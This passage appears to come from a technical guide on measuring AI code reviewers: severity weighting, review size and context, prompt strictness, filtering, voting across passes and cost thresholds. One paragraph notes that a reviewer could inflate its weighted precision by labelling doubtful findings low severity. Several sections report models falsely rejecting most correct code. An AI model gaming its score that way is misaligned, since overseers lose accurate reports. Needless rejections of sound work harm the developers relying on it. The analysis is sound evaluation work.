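A further step is to train a model on past ratings. Feng and colleagues trained four small models on about 4,000 reports and tested them on others. The best model got 56% of the severity levels right, compared with 44% for the same model with its best prompt instead of training. The 56% is probably optimistic, because they chose the training setup by its results on the test reports. Any correction also stops being valid when the team changes the model, the prompt or the scale.

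### Giving serious defects more weight in a score

If severity labels are reliable, a tester can give serious defects more weight when scoring a reviewer. Kumar and colleagues give critical findings a weight of 4, high 2, medium 1 and low 0.5. On their 150 test cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher unweighted F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.365 to 0.343. With the severity weights, Sonnet scored higher, at 0.543 to 0.485.

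The ranking of reviewers by weighted recall can depend on arbitrarily chosen weights. Suppose a test set has one critical defect with a weight of 4, two medium ones with a weight of 1 each and four low ones with a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 8. Reviewer A finds only the critical defect, and reviewer B finds the other six. Their ordinary recall is 14% and 86%, but their weighted recall is 50% each. If the critical defect had a weight of 10, A would score 71% and B 29%. A tester should choose the weights before seeing the results, ideally based on what such defects have cost the team, and publish recall for each severity level beside the combined score.

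People should label the severity of the defects, because a reviewer that supplied the labels would be grading itself. Even with human labels, weighted precision depends partly on the reviewer's own ratings, because a false alarm has no true severity and the scorer has to use the rating the reviewer gave it. A reviewer could then raise its score by rating its doubtful findings as low severity, without making any finding more accurate.

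## Choosing how much to give the reviewer at once

The same reviewer can do well or badly depending on how much it has to read at once. A review can be large because the change has many lines, because it contains many separate problems, or because the team supplies a lot of surrounding code as context. One of these often occurs without the others. Renaming a function across 40 files changes hundreds of lines and may cause no problems, while a ten-line function like `total_sales` could easily have three bugs. A one-line change may be impossible to judge without reading five other files.

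Before choosing a remedy, a team needs to know which aspect of size is making its reviewer worse. For example, splitting a change reduces the number of lines and problems per review but also removes context.

### Many problems in one change

The best evidence on the number of problems comes from SWR-Bench, where recall fell steeply as pull requests needed more changes (see the section on nitpicks). The table below shows Zeng and colleagues' full breakdown for PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates and group sizes.

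| Known problems | Pull requests | Recall | Precision | Comments per pull request | Problems found per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38.4% | 30.2% | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 139 | 24.5% | 35.1% | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 56 | 16.1% | 34.2% | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 11.8% | 29.6% | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 5 or more | 22 | 8.9% | 44.1% | 1.6 | 0.68 |

The 500 flawed pull requests average 1.90 problems each. Subtracting the problems in the other rows leaves about 170 for the 22 pull requests in the last row, or nearly eight each. The reviewer found 8.88% of these, which is about 15 problems, or 0.68 per pull request. If each of the 22 had exactly five problems, it would have found 5 × 0.0888 = 0.44 per pull request.

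The reviewer found about half a problem per review, whether there was one to find or eight. It also made about 1.3 comments on each pull request that needed no changes, almost the same number as on the flawed ones. Its output per review seems roughly constant.

This is an inference from averages, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test it. Pull requests that need many changes may also have problems that are harder to spot. PR-Review ran with its default settings, which may encourage short reports. The number of comments also depends on the model. With GPT-5, PR-Review made 2.3 comments per pull request and found 36% of all known problems, compared with 1.3 comments and 23% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

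If the inference is right, a short list of findings is weak evidence that the rest of a change is fine. A review loop would help only if it ran long enough. At half a problem per round, it would need about 16 rounds to find eight problems, and the reviewer would probably approve the change well before then.

### Many changed lines

Kumar and colleagues report that F1 fell about fifteenfold from the smallest changes to the largest, and they call diff size the dominant predictor of performance. These are their results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column follows from their description of the data, in which synthetic changes had at most 40 lines and real ones at least 20.

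| Changed lines | Cases | F1 | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 | All synthetic |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 | 8 synthetic, 2 real |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 | All real |
| 150 to 600 | 14 | 0.043 | All real |

The large drop comes where the cases switch from planted textbook bugs to real pull requests, so it can't be attributed to size. Only the last two rows use the same kind of case. Between them, F1 fell from 0.070 to 0.043 on 48 pull requests, a difference that could easily be chance.

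Another problem is that the labels count every block a real fix changed as a bug, so a longer fix had more bugs to find. The totals imply between four and five labeled bugs per real pull request, while Haiku made two findings on each, so its recall would have been below 50% even if every finding had been right. The low scores on long changes may therefore partly reflect the number of labeled problems, as in SWR-Bench, rather than the number of lines.

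The band scores are also inconsistent with the paper's overall F1 of 0.847 on synthetic cases. If 92 of the 100 synthetic cases scored 0.657 together, the other eight couldn't raise the total that far, so the paper must average the two figures differently or contain a mistake.

The paired-copy test suggested for nitpicks would also isolate the effect of length. The team would add harmless edits from the same repository, up to about 200 lines and then 1,000, instead of adding blemishes.

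### Why larger changes draw more findings

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of its review service, reports results from the company's own pull requests. The service returned findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5.

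The number of findings can vary between reviews even if each agent returns about the same number, because the service sends more agents to large or complex changes. The total therefore reflects the amount of reviewing as well as the state of the code.

The counts don't measure accuracy. If all 7.5 findings on a large change were real, the reviewer would have caught nearly all the defects in a change with eight, but only a quarter of them in a change with 30. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that rate doesn't include defects the service missed.

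The service made more than 10 findings per 1,000 changed lines in small changes and fewer than 7.5 in large ones. It may have missed more in the large changes, or they may have contained more moved or generated code with little to find. Telling these explanations apart would require a set of known defects for each size, which the announcement doesn't include.

A small change can be dangerous. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a production service looked routine but would have broken its authentication. The reviewer rated it critical, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

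### More surrounding code

*SWE-PRBench* found that scores fell when reviewers were given more context, even though extra context might be expected to prevent false alarms about code outside the diff. Kumar gave eight models three versions of each pull request in a sample of 100 from the benchmark's 350. The smallest version had the diff, a short model-written summary and basic information about the task. The second added code from around the change, and the third also added outlines of the tests. The score combines recall, precision and several smaller measures, with penalties for fabricated and redundant comments.

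| Model | Diff and summary | With surrounding code | With test outlines too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

All eight models did best with the diff and summary alone. The paper describes a decline with each addition of context, but both Mistral models recovered slightly at the last step. Adding the surrounding code did the most harm on problems that depend on unchanged code in the same file, where it should have helped. Sonnet's score on those problems fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

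Kumar blames diluted attention and advises teams to supply only the diff. The experiment doesn't really support that advice, because it didn't test long context. The three versions were about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is very short for a current model.

The surrounding code may also have displaced part of the change. The paper specifies at least 400 tokens for this code, but the total grew by only 200, so something else probably shrank. The diff section was already limited to four files, although the median pull request in the dataset changed six. The surrounding code also came from the version before the change, so the model had to reconcile it with the new lines.

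*AACR-Bench* compares ways of supplying context with somewhat larger differences between them. Zhang and colleagues had five models go through each change hunk by hunk (a hunk is one continuous block of changed lines), first without extra code and then with three similar pieces of code from the repository. The extra code changed recall by at most about three points and usually by less than one. (The paper also tried an older text-matching method, but its results appear next to the wrong models.)

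They also ran the models inside Claude Code, which decides what to read. Comments per pull request are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recall, by hunk | Precision | Comments per pull request | Recall, agent | Precision | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 37 | 10.1% | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 7.0% | 50 | 3.0% | 9.9% | 2.3 |
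| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.5% | 5.6% | 49 | 4.8% | 11.0% | 3.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 11.3% | 18 | 4.7% | 11.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% | 9.4% | 22 | 4.4% | 15.3% | 2.2 |

The agents made two or three comments on a whole pull request. Without an agent, the models made one or two comments on each hunk, and a pull request had about 21 hunks. This again fits the idea that a review produces a small number of comments however much it covers.

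Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents missed so much because their searches narrowed their view. That is possible, but a tendency to stop after a few comments would explain the low recall just as well. The comparison may also favor the hunk-by-hunk method, because the list of known issues includes many comments that models made earlier through an internal review system.

Trębacz and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 showed that letting a reviewer look things up doesn't have to lower recall. In SWR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues built an agent that could explore the code, and it did about as well as a plain prompt (an average F1 of 12.6% against 12.5%). The results seem to depend heavily on the model and on the tool around it.

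None of these studies varies the amount of context over a wide range with a 2026 model. A sensible default is to give the reviewer the whole diff and let it open other files when it needs them, then check on a test set that this doesn't reduce the number of real findings.

### Smaller changes

The advice to keep changes small comes from experience with human reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which large diffs made people worse at detecting defects and made their comments less useful. In a survey reported in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 28.5% of reviewers reported trouble tracking dependencies between files, and some wanted authors to split pull requests that were too broad.

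*Does Order Matter?* (2026), another study of human reviewers, warns that very small pull requests can lack context and very large ones spread attention too thin. It doesn't recommend an ideal number of files, but advises splitting a change only where the parts still make sense on their own. That seems right for models too, although the study didn't test them.

If a model reviewer's output per review is fixed, splitting a change into smaller ones should help it find more problems. At the rates in SWR-Bench, splitting a change with eight problems into five pull requests would raise the number of problems found from 0.7 to about two, and the number of comments from 1.6 to about seven.

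But the same arithmetic applies to sound code. Splitting a clean change into five would raise the number of false comments from 1.3 to 6.5. False rejections add up as well. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, and its errors on the five parts are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one part is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The false rejection rate on each smaller part would have to be about 2% to keep the overall chance of a false rejection near 10%. A team should therefore measure false rejections on small changes before making all its changes small.

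### Splitting the review instead

A team can leave a change whole and split up the review. The most extreme version is to review each hunk separately, which raised recall in *AACR-Bench* but produced 18 to 50 comments per pull request. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise from Alibaba and two universities. Fixed rules decide which files need review and which criteria apply, so the same change always gets the same treatment. One agent then reviews each file, with a limited set of tools for looking up code elsewhere. A separate model, which sees only the diff, removes comments that it can refute.

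On *AACR-Bench*, this system had an F1 of 25.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code. It also beat Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with each of the six models tested. According to the paper's summary, it used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens.

Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that splitting by file helped, because the system also changed the file selection, the tools and the filtering. Several people, including Li and Zhuang, worked on both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The filter should also be tested separately because, like HalluJudge, it has no access to evidence in other files.

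Dividing the work by type of issue avoids that kind of blind spot. Anthropic has each agent look for a different class of issue in the diff and the surrounding code, so one might check security and another logic. Every agent can still see how the files fit together, but each has to read the whole change, however long it is, which takes more compute. Repeated general passes over the whole change have the same advantage and drawbacks, and in Zeng and colleagues' test the gains leveled off after five passes.

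Some tools skip part of a large change. PR-Review may drop files it rates as less important when a change is too long for the model. LazyLLM, an open-source toolkit with a review pipeline, cuts an overlong diff at a file boundary and adds a warning that names the skipped files. In pull requests with more than 3,000 lines or 50 files, it also lowers the limit on files checked in its verification step from 20 to 10. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, is to send more agents to larger changes.

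An approval shouldn't cover files that the reviewer never read. The software that runs the reviewer can record which files it supplied and hold back the verdict until a review has covered the rest.

### Defects that span files

Splitting a review by file loses defects that are visible only when someone reads two files together. Suppose one pull request contains these two changes:

```python
# sales.py
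def total_sales(sales, first_day, end_day):
    """Add up sales from first_day up to, but not including, end_day."""
    return sum(s["amount"] for s in sales
               if first_day <= s["day"] < end_day)

# report.py
june_total = total_sales(sales, first_day=1, end_day=30)
```

The function matches its description, and the call appears to request all of June. Each file could pass its own review, yet the report leaves out June 30. An agent reviewing `report.py` could find the mismatch by opening `sales.py`, but only if it thought to check what `end_day` means.

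If the call were in a file that the pull request didn't touch, even a reviewer with the whole diff would miss it. According to Anthropic's announcement, the service found a bug of this kind in TrueNAS, a storage system. The pull request reorganized some encryption code, and a type mismatch in existing code next to it erased stored encryption keys at every sync.

Zhang and colleagues recorded how much context each of their 1,505 known issues required. About half (754) needed only the diff, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 (15%) needed other files or information about the pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on pull requests by coding agents named an existing item outside the change. The share was higher in larger repositories.

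The 6.5% figure is probably too low, because the study's matching program misses many references and a comment can depend on other code without naming it. Both figures also count only problems that somebody noticed, so if reviewers often overlook defects that span files, the true share is higher than either.

One possible safeguard is an extra pass over the whole change that checks only whether the files agree, for example on argument meanings, units and return values. None of these studies tested this, but it should take much less work than a second full review.

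A team that tests a split review should separately score defects that span files, because splitting could lose several of them while raising overall recall. If these defects make up 15% of the total, as in *AACR-Bench*, a test set of 100 defects would contain only about 15 of them, and a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 25 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 100 defects that span files, so the team will probably have to collect them on purpose.

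## Wording the prompt for strictness or restraint

A team can make a reviewer report more by telling it to be strict, or ask for restraint with an instruction such as "report only issues you are sure about". Either instruction can change both the number of real defects the reviewer reports and the number of false alarms, so a team that measures only one could mistake a trade-off between them for an improvement.

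### The precision-recall curve

In an invented example, a test set has 10 known defects, and the reviewer gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1, as in OpenAI's recipe. The team can show developers only the findings above some cutoff. To choose the cutoff, it calculates precision and recall at several values.

| Confidence cutoff | Findings shown | Real | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
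| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 60% |

Plotting precision against recall at every cutoff gives the precision-recall curve. Lowering the cutoff only adds findings, so recall can't fall. Precision usually falls, because low-confidence findings are more often wrong, though it can rise briefly when the next finding added is real. No cutoff recovers four of the defects, because the reviewer never reported them.

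Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5 moves the team along the same precision-recall curve, where it catches two more defects and gets five false alarms. If the team instead lets the reviewer run code, and the reviewer returns 10 findings of which 7 are real, precision and recall are both 70%. The old reviewer can't match that at any cutoff, so the team has moved to a better curve.

F1 is a poor way to choose between points on one curve. Here, cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 both give an F1 of 0.5, but developers see five false alarms at the 0.5 cutoff and two at the 0.7 cutoff.

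Prompt wording is a cruder control than a cutoff. Each wording gives only one point on a precision-recall curve, which doesn't show whether the reviewer moved along its old curve or onto a new one. The answer is clear only if precision or recall improves and the other doesn't get worse. If recall rises and precision falls, lowering the cutoff with the old prompt might have had the same effect.

Better wording can improve both precision and recall. In the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues built, a plain prompt averaged 9.2% precision and 20.4% recall over three models, while PR-Review's more elaborate prompt averaged 15.4% and 24.1% with the same models. PR-Review also prepares the diff differently, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement.

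### CriticGPT and the cost of catching more

OpenAI researchers met this trade-off in 2024 with models that are now old. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They tested it on two kinds of bug:

- Inserted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle mistakes and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.
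- Naturally occurring bugs. These were ChatGPT's own mistakes, from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. They were typically easier for people to spot, as one would expect of bugs that a person had already spotted.

Contractors also reviewed the code themselves, taking a median of about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But the models' critiques had far more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the contractors' did. CriticGPT had fewer than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high".

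The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model, and McAleese and colleagues think this was the main reason they caught fewer bugs than the models did, ahead of lack of knowledge and the difficulty of the task. So the contractors were probably more cautious than the models and also on a different curve.

Among the models too, a critique with more claims was more likely to include the known bug, and models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. A critic with a low threshold for reporting problems will report more of both, so this correlation doesn't show that hallucinating helps. The comparison also counts both nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as spurious claims, so a critic that added true but trivial remarks would look as bad as one that made things up.

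Rather than train a separate model for each level of caution, the researchers set the balance with a search when the critic runs. It works as follows:

1. The program forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some part of the code, and samples four versions of that comment.
2. A reward model, which has learned to predict how contractors would rate a critique, scores the four. The program keeps the best two.
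3. The program forces each of these to add another comment, again in four versions, and keeps the best two of the eight results.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The program picks the one with the highest value of

score + λ × number of comments,

where λ is a bonus for length that the researchers choose.

Suppose each comment in a critique adds λ to its score. In an invented example, a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the long one does. The totals are equal at λ = 0.2. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results.

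Changing λ makes CriticGPT's critiques either more complete, with more spurious claims, or less complete, with fewer. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more complete but couldn't make them very precise, so ChatGPT had a worse trade-off. The difference came from training, since even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computing power.

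Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques contained fewer spurious claims than equally complete critiques from CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for helping people rate model answers for training, which was OpenAI's purpose, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process for each setting to find out. Their test code was also short, with no other files to look up, so the size of the trade-off could be quite different for a real pull request.

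### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can make a reviewer stricter without telling it to be strict. Jin and Chen had five models judge the same functions under three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected function if the answer was no. These are the results on HumanEval.

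| Model | False rejections, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False approvals, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
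| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

The fullest prompt, which asked for both an explanation and a fix, raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 43 to 120 of 164 and lowered its false approvals from 4 to 0. Claude's false rejections rose from 43 to 59, and its false approvals fell from 4 to 1. For GPT-4o, asking for an explanation had already eliminated false approvals, so also asking for a fix only added 24 false rejections.

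These counts come from a test in which half of the functions were buggy. Suppose a team receives 100 submissions, 20 of them flawed, and GPT-4o has the same error rates on them.

| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions rejected | 80 × 26.2% = 21.0 | 80 × 73.2% = 58.5 |
| Flawed submissions rejected | 20 × 97.6% = 19.5 | 20 × 100% = 20 |
| Share of rejections that are deserved | 19.5 / 40.5 = 48% | 20 / 78.5 = 25% |
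| Flawed submissions approved | 0.5 | 0 |

The longer prompt stops one more flawed submission in every 200 and wrongly rejects 75 more sound ones. Some teams may accept that, depending on how harmful each error is for them, but most would probably be surprised that asking for an explanation had this effect.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o approved 121 correct functions and 4 buggy ones under the short prompt. Under the longest prompt, it rejected 77 of those 121 correct functions, or 64%. Overturning 64% of the approvals at random would have caught all four buggy functions with a probability of 0.64⁴, or about one in six, so the gain from the longest prompt is hard to distinguish from chance.

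The same check gives a different result on the larger MBPP set. With the short prompt, GPT-4o approved 19 buggy functions. When asked for an explanation, it approved none, but its rejections of correct functions rose from 184 to about 380 of 513. Random rejection at that rate would have caught all 19 about once in 20,000 tries, so asking for an explanation did help GPT-4o pick out buggy code.

### Models that did not follow the pattern

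Mistral became more lenient when the prompt asked it to explain its judgment. Its false rejection rate fell on all three test sets (from 60.9% to 47.8% on MBPP, for example), and its false approvals on HumanEval more than doubled. When the prompt also asked for a fix, Mistral became stricter than it had been under the original prompt.

Asking for an explanation hardly changed Gemini's error rates, though both fell slightly on HumanEval. Claude's false rejection rate on MBPP also fell a little, from 58.5% to 55.7%, when the prompt asked for an explanation, but rose to 62.3% when it asked for a fix.

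On QuixBugs, which has only 40 programs, Llama with the fullest prompt rejected 77.5% of the correct programs and approved 30% of the buggy ones, so a buggy program was more likely to be approved than a correct one. Both error rates were lower with the verdict-only prompt. A stricter-looking prompt can evidently increase both kinds of error in a weak model.

Some of these differences are noise. Jin and Chen report results for the same full prompt again in a later test of a filter. There, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Gemini's second figure is about the same as its rate with the verdict-only prompt, so the full prompt may not have changed its rate. GPT-4o's was 70.7%, close to the first result and still far above 26.2%.

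It is unclear why asking for an explanation would make GPT-4o stricter, since the model gave its verdict before writing any reasoning. One possible cause is that a "yes" ends the task in the fullest prompt at the first of three steps, which could suggest to a model that "no" is the expected answer. A team could test this by asking for a justification either way, such as by having the reviewer cite the lines that satisfy each part of the requirement. It could also ask for the reasoning before the verdict.

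### Asking only for serious or certain issues

Teams that are tired of false alarms usually ask the model for restraint. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may take review instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" or "be conservative" literally and report less. Anthropic advises asking for everything and filtering in a separate pass.

The same wording may have hidden fewer bugs with older models. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that previous models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, so prompts written for those models could now give unexpected results. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.8 as literal in its guidance for that model, particularly at lower effort settings (effort controls how much a model thinks before answering). A line that a team added years ago to make a reviewer comment less could therefore be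 keeping bugs out of its reviews today, and nobody would notice from reading them.

Anthropic doesn't say how much a cautious prompt reduces recall, but CodeRabbit, which sells a code-review tool, reported that critical findings fell from 35 to 29 when it tried Opus 4.8. Its working explanation is that the model followed conservative instructions more literally than earlier models had.

That explanation is doubtful. A model that obeyed "only report high-severity issues" should have dropped its minor findings first, but CodeRabbit reports that findings shifted from the middle of the severity range toward the bottom. Perhaps Opus 4.8 found much the same defects and rated them lower. A fall of six findings could also be chance. CodeRabbit didn't run the same model on the same changes without the conservative wording as a control.

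A reviewer asked to report only issues that are both serious and certain can omit a finding that fails either test. It would leave out the suspected data loss in the severity example because that issue is uncertain, and comment 6 on `total_sales` because that issue isn't serious. It might still report the imaginary crash on an empty list if it is confident enough that the crash is real.

It is also unclear whether a reviewer told to be cautious finds the same problems but leaves some out of its report, or stops looking earlier. In the first case, a filter applied after the review could replace the cautious instruction, but in the second, the prompt has to change. To find out which is happening, a team could keep the cautious instruction and also ask the reviewer to list every suspicion it dropped. If the missing defects are on that list, the reviewer found them and withheld them. If they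 aren't, either the instruction narrowed the search or the reviewer missed them by chance.

Specific limits are probably safer than an instruction to "be conservative", because the reviewer doesn't have to interpret the word and a person can check whether it followed each rule. In a sample instruction file from a course on pull-request review, Anthropic reserves the "Important" label for findings that would break behavior, leak data or breach a policy. The file allows at most five nitpicks per review, with a count of the rest, and excludes generated files and anything that automated checks already enforce. The count shows how many nitpicks the reviewer left out, but not whether any of them was a mislabeled serious defect.

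Effort settings can have a similar effect to prompt wording. CodeRabbit found that less thinking lowered Opus 4.8's precision by four points, and that a very high effort setting raised Opus 5's precision but lowered its coverage. A team that changes the prompt and the effort setting at the same time won't know which one changed the results.

### One restrained pass or a broad search with a filter

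Suppose a team tries a restrained prompt and a broad one on a test set containing 100 defects. The restrained prompt returns 40 findings, of which 28 are real, and the broad prompt returns 150, of which 60 are real. The team then runs the broad list through one of two filters.

| Method | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained pass | 28 | 12 | 70% | 28% |
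| Broad pass, no filter | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60% |
| Broad pass, good filter (keeps 85% of real, 20% of false) | 51 | 18 | 74% | 51% |
| Broad pass, weak filter (keeps 60% of real, 40% of false) | 36 | 36 | 50% | 36% |

The broad pass with the good filter beats the restrained pass on both measures. With the weak filter, it finds a few more defects than the restrained pass but raises three times as many false alarms. If the restrained reviewer reported a subset of the broad list, it kept 47% of the real findings and 13% of the false ones. A separate filter would then have to distinguish real findings from false ones better than that to be worth using.

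Filtering findings after the review has some advantages over prompting the reviewer to be cautious. A filter can look at one finding at a time and run code to check it, while a cautious reviewer may rely only on its own confidence. As with a cap on comments, the team can read what the filter discarded. It can also adjust the filter without repeating the review.

Jin and Chen's results allow a rough comparison, since their fullest prompt produces a strict reviewer and their filter runs the fixes that reviewer proposes. The table averages the five models' error rates.

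| Test set | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, full prompt and filter | False approvals, verdict only | False approvals, full prompt and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 16.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 28.9% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 16.5% |

The strict prompt with a filter had fewer errors of both kinds on every set, which no single-pass prompt had achieved, however cautious. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, while the verdict-only prompt had none. Even with those tests, GPT-4o gained little. On HumanEval, its false rejection rate was 23.2% with the full prompt and filter and 26.2% with the verdict-only prompt. On MBPP, the rates were 40.0% and 35.9%, so the filter didn't fully offset the extra false rejections from the longer prompt, although false approvals fell from 3.7% to 0.4%.

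Commercial reviewers also use the broad design. In Anthropic's service, a verification step checks the parallel agents' findings against how the code behaves before a developer sees them. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the service. This shows that many findings pass the filter, but not how a single restrained pass by the same model would have done. The share of pull requests with comments also doesn't measure recall.

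The broad design requires a longer review and then a check of all the findings, most of which may be false. For a small change in unimportant code, a single pass with a cautious prompt may well be good enough.

### Merging several passes

A reviewer's findings vary from run to run, so a team can also search more widely by running the same prompt several times. Zeng and colleagues had a model review each change up to ten times, then told a model to combine the reports, keeping the valid points and discarding the mistaken ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, merging ten reviews raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%.

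Recall and F1 together determine the precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.219 × 0.304 / (0.609 − 0.219) ≈ 17%,

almost exactly what it was for a single pass (16.9%). Recall more than doubled at the same precision, so merging reached a better curve. Developers would still see more false alarms. The reviewer went from about 0.8 comments per pull request to about 1.7, and the number of false ones rose from about 0.65 to 1.4.

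Ten passes found far fewer of the known problems than the 78% expected if the passes were independent and every problem had the same 13.9% chance of turning up in each. Some problems are evidently easy for a given model and others nearly impossible, and the merging step may also have thrown out real findings. The overlap between runs fits this difference in difficulty. If a model found a random quarter of the 950 or so known problems in each of five runs, only about one problem would turn up in all five, but 27 did in Zeng and colleagues' runs.

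Most of the gain came from the first few passes. Five merged passes of Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 20.5%, slightly above the 19.4% of a single pass of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost about 0.37 cents per pull request, compared with 0.59 for Pro. Merging also helped Pro, whose F1 rose to 23.8% with five passes. The passes can run at the same time, so most of the delay comes from merging, which took about 13 seconds for five reports.

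Zeng and colleagues left the merging to a model's judgment. A team could instead use a fixed rule that keeps a finding only if enough passes report it. Suppose an artifact set has 10 real defects, each with a 40% chance of appearing in any one pass, and 50 possible false alarms, each with a 10% chance. Five independent passes would give these expected results.

| Rule | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
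|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single pass | 4.0 | 5.0 | 44% | 40% |
| Reported in at least 1 of 5 passes | 9.2 | 20.5 | 31% | 92% |
| Reported in at least 2 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 62% | 66% |
| Reported in at least 3 of 5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 88% | 32% |

The number of passes in which a finding must appear acts as a cutoff, and changing it moves the reviewer along a new precision-recall curve. Requiring two of five passes gives higher precision and recall than a single pass. Keeping every finding gives the highest recall but the lowest precision, because real findings recur and merge into one while false alarms tend to differ from pass to pass.

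That last assumption is weak because a model's errors tend to recur, as they did in the jury experiments. A false objection that the model repeats will pass the vote more easily than a subtle bug it reports only once. A team can check for this by comparing how often its adjudicated false findings and real findings recur. If the rates are about the same, voting won't raise precision.

Trying many wordings, cutoffs and voting rules on one test set and keeping the best also tends to overstate how well the chosen setting works. With 50 defects and a recall near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. If a team tried ten equally good settings whose results varied independently, the highest measured recall would be about 11 points too high on average. The team should therefore choose the setting on one half of its defects and measure its recall on the other half.

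## Setting the acceptance threshold when errors cost unequal amounts

A wrong monthly total usually costs a shop more than the ten minutes a developer spends defending a correct function. Precision and recall don't reflect that difference, so a team has to weigh the costs itself when it chooses a cutoff, a prompt or a number of review rounds.

### The rule for a single verdict

Let A be the cost of a false approval, R the cost of a false rejection, and p the probability that the artifact has a defect that should stop it. Approving the artifact costs p × A on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R. Rejecting is cheaper when

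p × A > (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to p > R / (A + R).

If a false approval costs 20 times as much as a false rejection, the team should reject when the chance of a defect is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Let R be the cost of a false rejection. At a 3% chance of a defect, approving costs 0.6R on average and rejecting costs 0.97R, so the team should approve. At 10%, approving costs 2R and rejecting costs 0.9R, so the team should reject.

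Rules like this come from cost-sensitive classification, and Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is a standard reference. A and R are extra costs compared with the right decision. A therefore excludes the work of fixing the defect, which the team must do either way, but includes the damage the defect does before anyone notices it. R includes the time spent checking the objection, the delay, and the risk that an agent breaks correct code while trying to address the objection.

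Few teams know these costs precisely. It may be easier to ask how many needless rejections a team would tolerate to prevent one false approval. Doubling that number from 20 to 40 roughly halves the threshold, to 2.4%.

### Whether 5% means 5%

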